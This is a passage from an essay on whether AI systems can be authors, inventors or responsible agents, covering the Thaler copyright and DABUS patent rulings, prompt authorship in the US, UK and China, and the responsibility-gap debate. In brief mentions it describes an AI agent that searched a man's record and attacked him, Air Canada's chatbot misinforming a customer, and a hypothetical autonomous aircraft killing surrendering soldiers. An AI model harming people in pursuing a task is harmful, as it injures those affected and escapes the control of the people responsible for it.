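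She did not claim that every author must meet all these conditions. Many authors have no children, and married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books whose copyright they could not legally own. She used the provisions as evidence of what Congress meant by "author", and did not offer a theory of authorship.

Only one sentence of the opinion bears directly on agency: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." Millett does not argue for this claim, and her conclusion hardly depends on it, since a machine with intentions would still have no surviving spouse to inherit its rights. She also quotes a federal commission's 1978 description of the computer as an "inert instrument" that can do only what people direct it to do. This description is close to Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, and it does not fit a program like AlphaGo. But Millett quotes it to show how people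 understood authorship when Congress passed the Act. She allows that people may one day build machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and leaves that case to Congress and the Copyright Office.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider this because he had not argued it before the Copyright Office. He had told the Office the opposite, and only later told the district court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". So no court has examined how the picture was made, for example whether Thaler chose the subject or discarded many other pictures first. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, without comment. That refusal is not a ruling on the merits.

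### DABUS

Thaler calls another of his programs DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". In the autumn of 2018 he applied for two British patents, one for a food container and one for a light that attracts attention in an emergency. He declared that DABUS was the inventor and he was not.

Lord Kitchin (2023) gave the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment against Thaler in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Under the Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention, and a patent can go only to the inventor or to somebody whose right comes through the inventor, such as an employer. Kitchin held that the inventor must therefore be a human being. Thaler's machine DABUS is not a person, so it had no right to pass on to him. Thaler also relied on the rule that the owner of a thing owns what it produces,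 as a farmer owns his cow's calf. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2023), that rule does not apply because an invention is not tangible property.

Kitchin's conclusion that DABUS had devised nothing rests on his reading of "deviser" as a person who devises, not on evidence of what the program did. The patent office could not question Thaler's account of the facts, so the judges assumed it was true, and Kitchin points out that nobody has ever investigated it. He adds that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

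The Australian judge Jonathan Beach had come closer to taking a view about agency when he ruled in 2021 that DABUS could be an inventor under Australian law. "We are both created and create," he wrote. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" This resembles Turing's point about teaching, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that something made cannot itself make things. Beach's linguistic argument is weaker. He observed that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a machine. But a machine washes dishes in the loose sense in which oxygen rusts iron. Five judges overturned his ruling the next year, and the High Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal. According to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), the High Court was less willing than Kitchin to take Thaler's statements at face value.

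The European Patent Office and the American courts also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office checks only whether the paperwork is in order. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a compromise in 2024. It required a human inventor, but let Thaler name himself and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. That wording credits Thaler with starting the activity and leaves open who or what worked out the shape of the container, though only Thaler stood to gain a patent.

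### How much does a person have to contribute?

Most people who use an image generator want the credit that Thaler refused. Suppose the woman who scheduled her brother's birthday greeting wants to add a picture of the raft they once built. She types a description into a generator, rewrites it forty times, and keeps the picture in which the raft is starting to sink. Countries differ on whether she is the picture's author.

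In the United States, she is probably not the picture's author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) announced that copyright covers such a picture only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. The Office thinks that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person that much control. One reason, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, is that models do not consistently follow instructions. The man whose Midjourney picture won a prize in a state art competition told the Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Office still refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts the generator had made. The woman could claim anything creative that she painted into the picture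 herself, or her arrangement of several such pictures in an album.

Britain has had a rule since 1988 for works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author (quoted in Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*). That could be the company that built the generator or the woman who used it. In 2006 Kitchin, then a High Court judge, applied the rule to the images in an arcade pool game. He held that the designer had made the arrangements, because he had devised the elements of the game and written the program. The player's shots determined which images appeared, but the player had contributed nothing artistic. The woman has a better claim than the player, since she at least described the picture she wanted.

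The British rule may not last. In March 2026 the government said it would keep the rule under review and preferred to remove it, as PM Kat reports in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post on an intellectual property blog.

A Chinese court has been more willing to treat people who write prompts as authors. A man named Li had used the generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger had used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the program could not be an author but that Li was one, because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and kept adjusting them until the picture satisfied him. It awarded him 500 yuan. By the same reasoning, the woman would be the author of the sinking raft.

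The US Copyright Office requires the person to have determined the details of the picture, while the British rule requires only that the person arranged for it to be made. The Beijing court found Li's choices and effort sufficient, although he could not have predicted where each line would fall.

Under the strict American position, if the woman had given the same forty instructions to her flatmate, and the flatmate had painted the raft, the flatmate would be the author. The Copyright Office denies the woman authorship because she did not make the decisions that the flatmate would have made. When the generator makes those decisions, nobody gets the credit. This makes sense if copyright exists to encourage people to create things, since a machine, as Millett notes, does not respond to economic incentives. It is much harder to reconcile with the view that the generator only did what the woman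 told it to do.

### Does an author have to answer for the work?

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented Thaler in London and Washington, thinks the law should not discriminate between people and machines that do the same creative work. The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, argues that this view is based only on the output. Like Gaut, she uses an example of spilled paint, but it shows only that accidents have no author. She holds that authorship requires agency, responsibility and expression, and that today's AI systems lack them. She reads the American ruling as a position on what authorship really is, but the court decided less than that.

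When researchers began to list ChatGPT as a co-author, scientific journals applied the condition that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would accept no language model as an author, because a program cannot be held accountable. This is a good rule for scientific papers, since readers need somebody who will explain the data and correct mistakes.

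The requirement that an author be answerable fits other kinds of work less well. A six-year-old who draws a horse is the author of the drawing, although she can hardly answer for anything as an adult can. If authorship required being answerable for harm, it would exclude her as well as machines. She is responsible for the drawing only in the sense that it looks as it does because of what she decided to draw. If that is enough for authorship, we would have to look at how a particular program works to know whether it qualifies.

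### The responsibility gap

Being answerable matters more when a machine has done damage. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a *responsibility gap*. We usually blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. The makers of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to prevent it. If the machine cannot be responsible either, there may be nobody to blame.

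In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers had warned that it might choose unexpected targets, and the officer who sent it had not told it to attack prisoners. Sparrow thought the aircraft could not be responsible because nobody could punish it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

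Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that in such cases the machine may be responsible even though no human is, and whether or not anyone can punish it. He is right to separate responsibility from punishment, since a murderer who dies before his trial was still responsible for the murder. Tollon's main argument is that responsibility cannot require inner states such as intentions, because we never observe anybody else's. He proposes judging machines by how they function instead.

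But intentions can matter even if we cannot observe them. A jury cannot look into a driver's mind, so it uses his behaviour as evidence of whether he aimed at the pedestrian or failed to see her. Whether a machine intended something can still matter too, even though the problem of other minds makes it harder to know.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Tollon that a machine could in principle be a moral agent, even without consciousness, but denies that existing systems are. On this view, they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. They also lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. Semler distinguishes being able to act wrongly from being responsible for it, which people often confuse. A four-year-old who pushes another child into a pond has arguably done something wrong, but we do not blame her as we would an adult.

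A machine that resembled the four-year-old in this respect would create a real gap in responsibility, because it would have done wrong and perhaps nobody would be responsible. But if Semler is right about existing systems, the damage they do is more like damage from a burst dam, which does nothing wrong. When a dam bursts, we ask who built it and who was supposed to inspect it.

Since Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, it has become harder to describe what some agents do without mentioning intentions. For example, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh first searched his record. This is some evidence against the claim that such systems never act intentionally, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they lack moral understanding.

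Some responsibility gaps also look smaller when we ask what the people involved knew. Someone who releases a system she cannot predict takes a risk with other people's interests, and we can blame her for that. But taking a risk is a lesser fault than deliberately doing the harm. If Sparrow's officer had taken every reasonable precaution and the prisoners had still been killed, we might not be able to blame him even for the risk.

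### Laws against blaming the machine

A defendant who wants to escape blame has a reason to describe a machine as a subject. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. When he brought a claim, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the suggestion remarkable and ordered the airline to pay.

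California has since barred this defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a similar rule for consumer protection cases in 2024.

AB 316 prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, without denying that such a system can act on its own. It does not make every developer or user liable, because the person harmed must still prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Matthias was worried about unforeseeable harm, so his problem partly remains.

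### Pigs, a macaque and companies

When an animal does harm, people have long distinguished between who acted and who should pay. If a dog bites a postman, in many places the owner must pay even if she was not careless. But courts have sometimes punished the animal itself. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned a sow to death for killing a five-year-old boy. It did not convict her six piglets, which had blood on them, because nobody could prove that they had taken part. Today we would say that the sow killed the boy but was not to blame.

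Animals can also produce something without being credited for it. In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia pressed the button of a photographer's camera and took a picture of itself. An animal rights organisation sued for copyright on its behalf. An American appeals court ruled in 2018 that animals cannot bring such a claim, and it did not have to deny that the macaque had pressed the button.

Companies are almost the reverse case, because American law considers an employer the author of a logo that its staff designer drew. Thaler argued that if a company can be an author, a machine can be one too. Millett replied that under the statute the employer is "considered" the author, which means that a human being creates the work and the law immediately transfers the author's position to the company. Likewise, a court can fine a company for a crime its employees committed without settling whether the company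 is an agent in its own right.

Thaler's defeats therefore do not show that his machines did nothing, and a victory would not have shown that they were subjects. A Californian court could similarly order the operator of an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh to pay damages without deciding whether the attacker was the operator or the agent.
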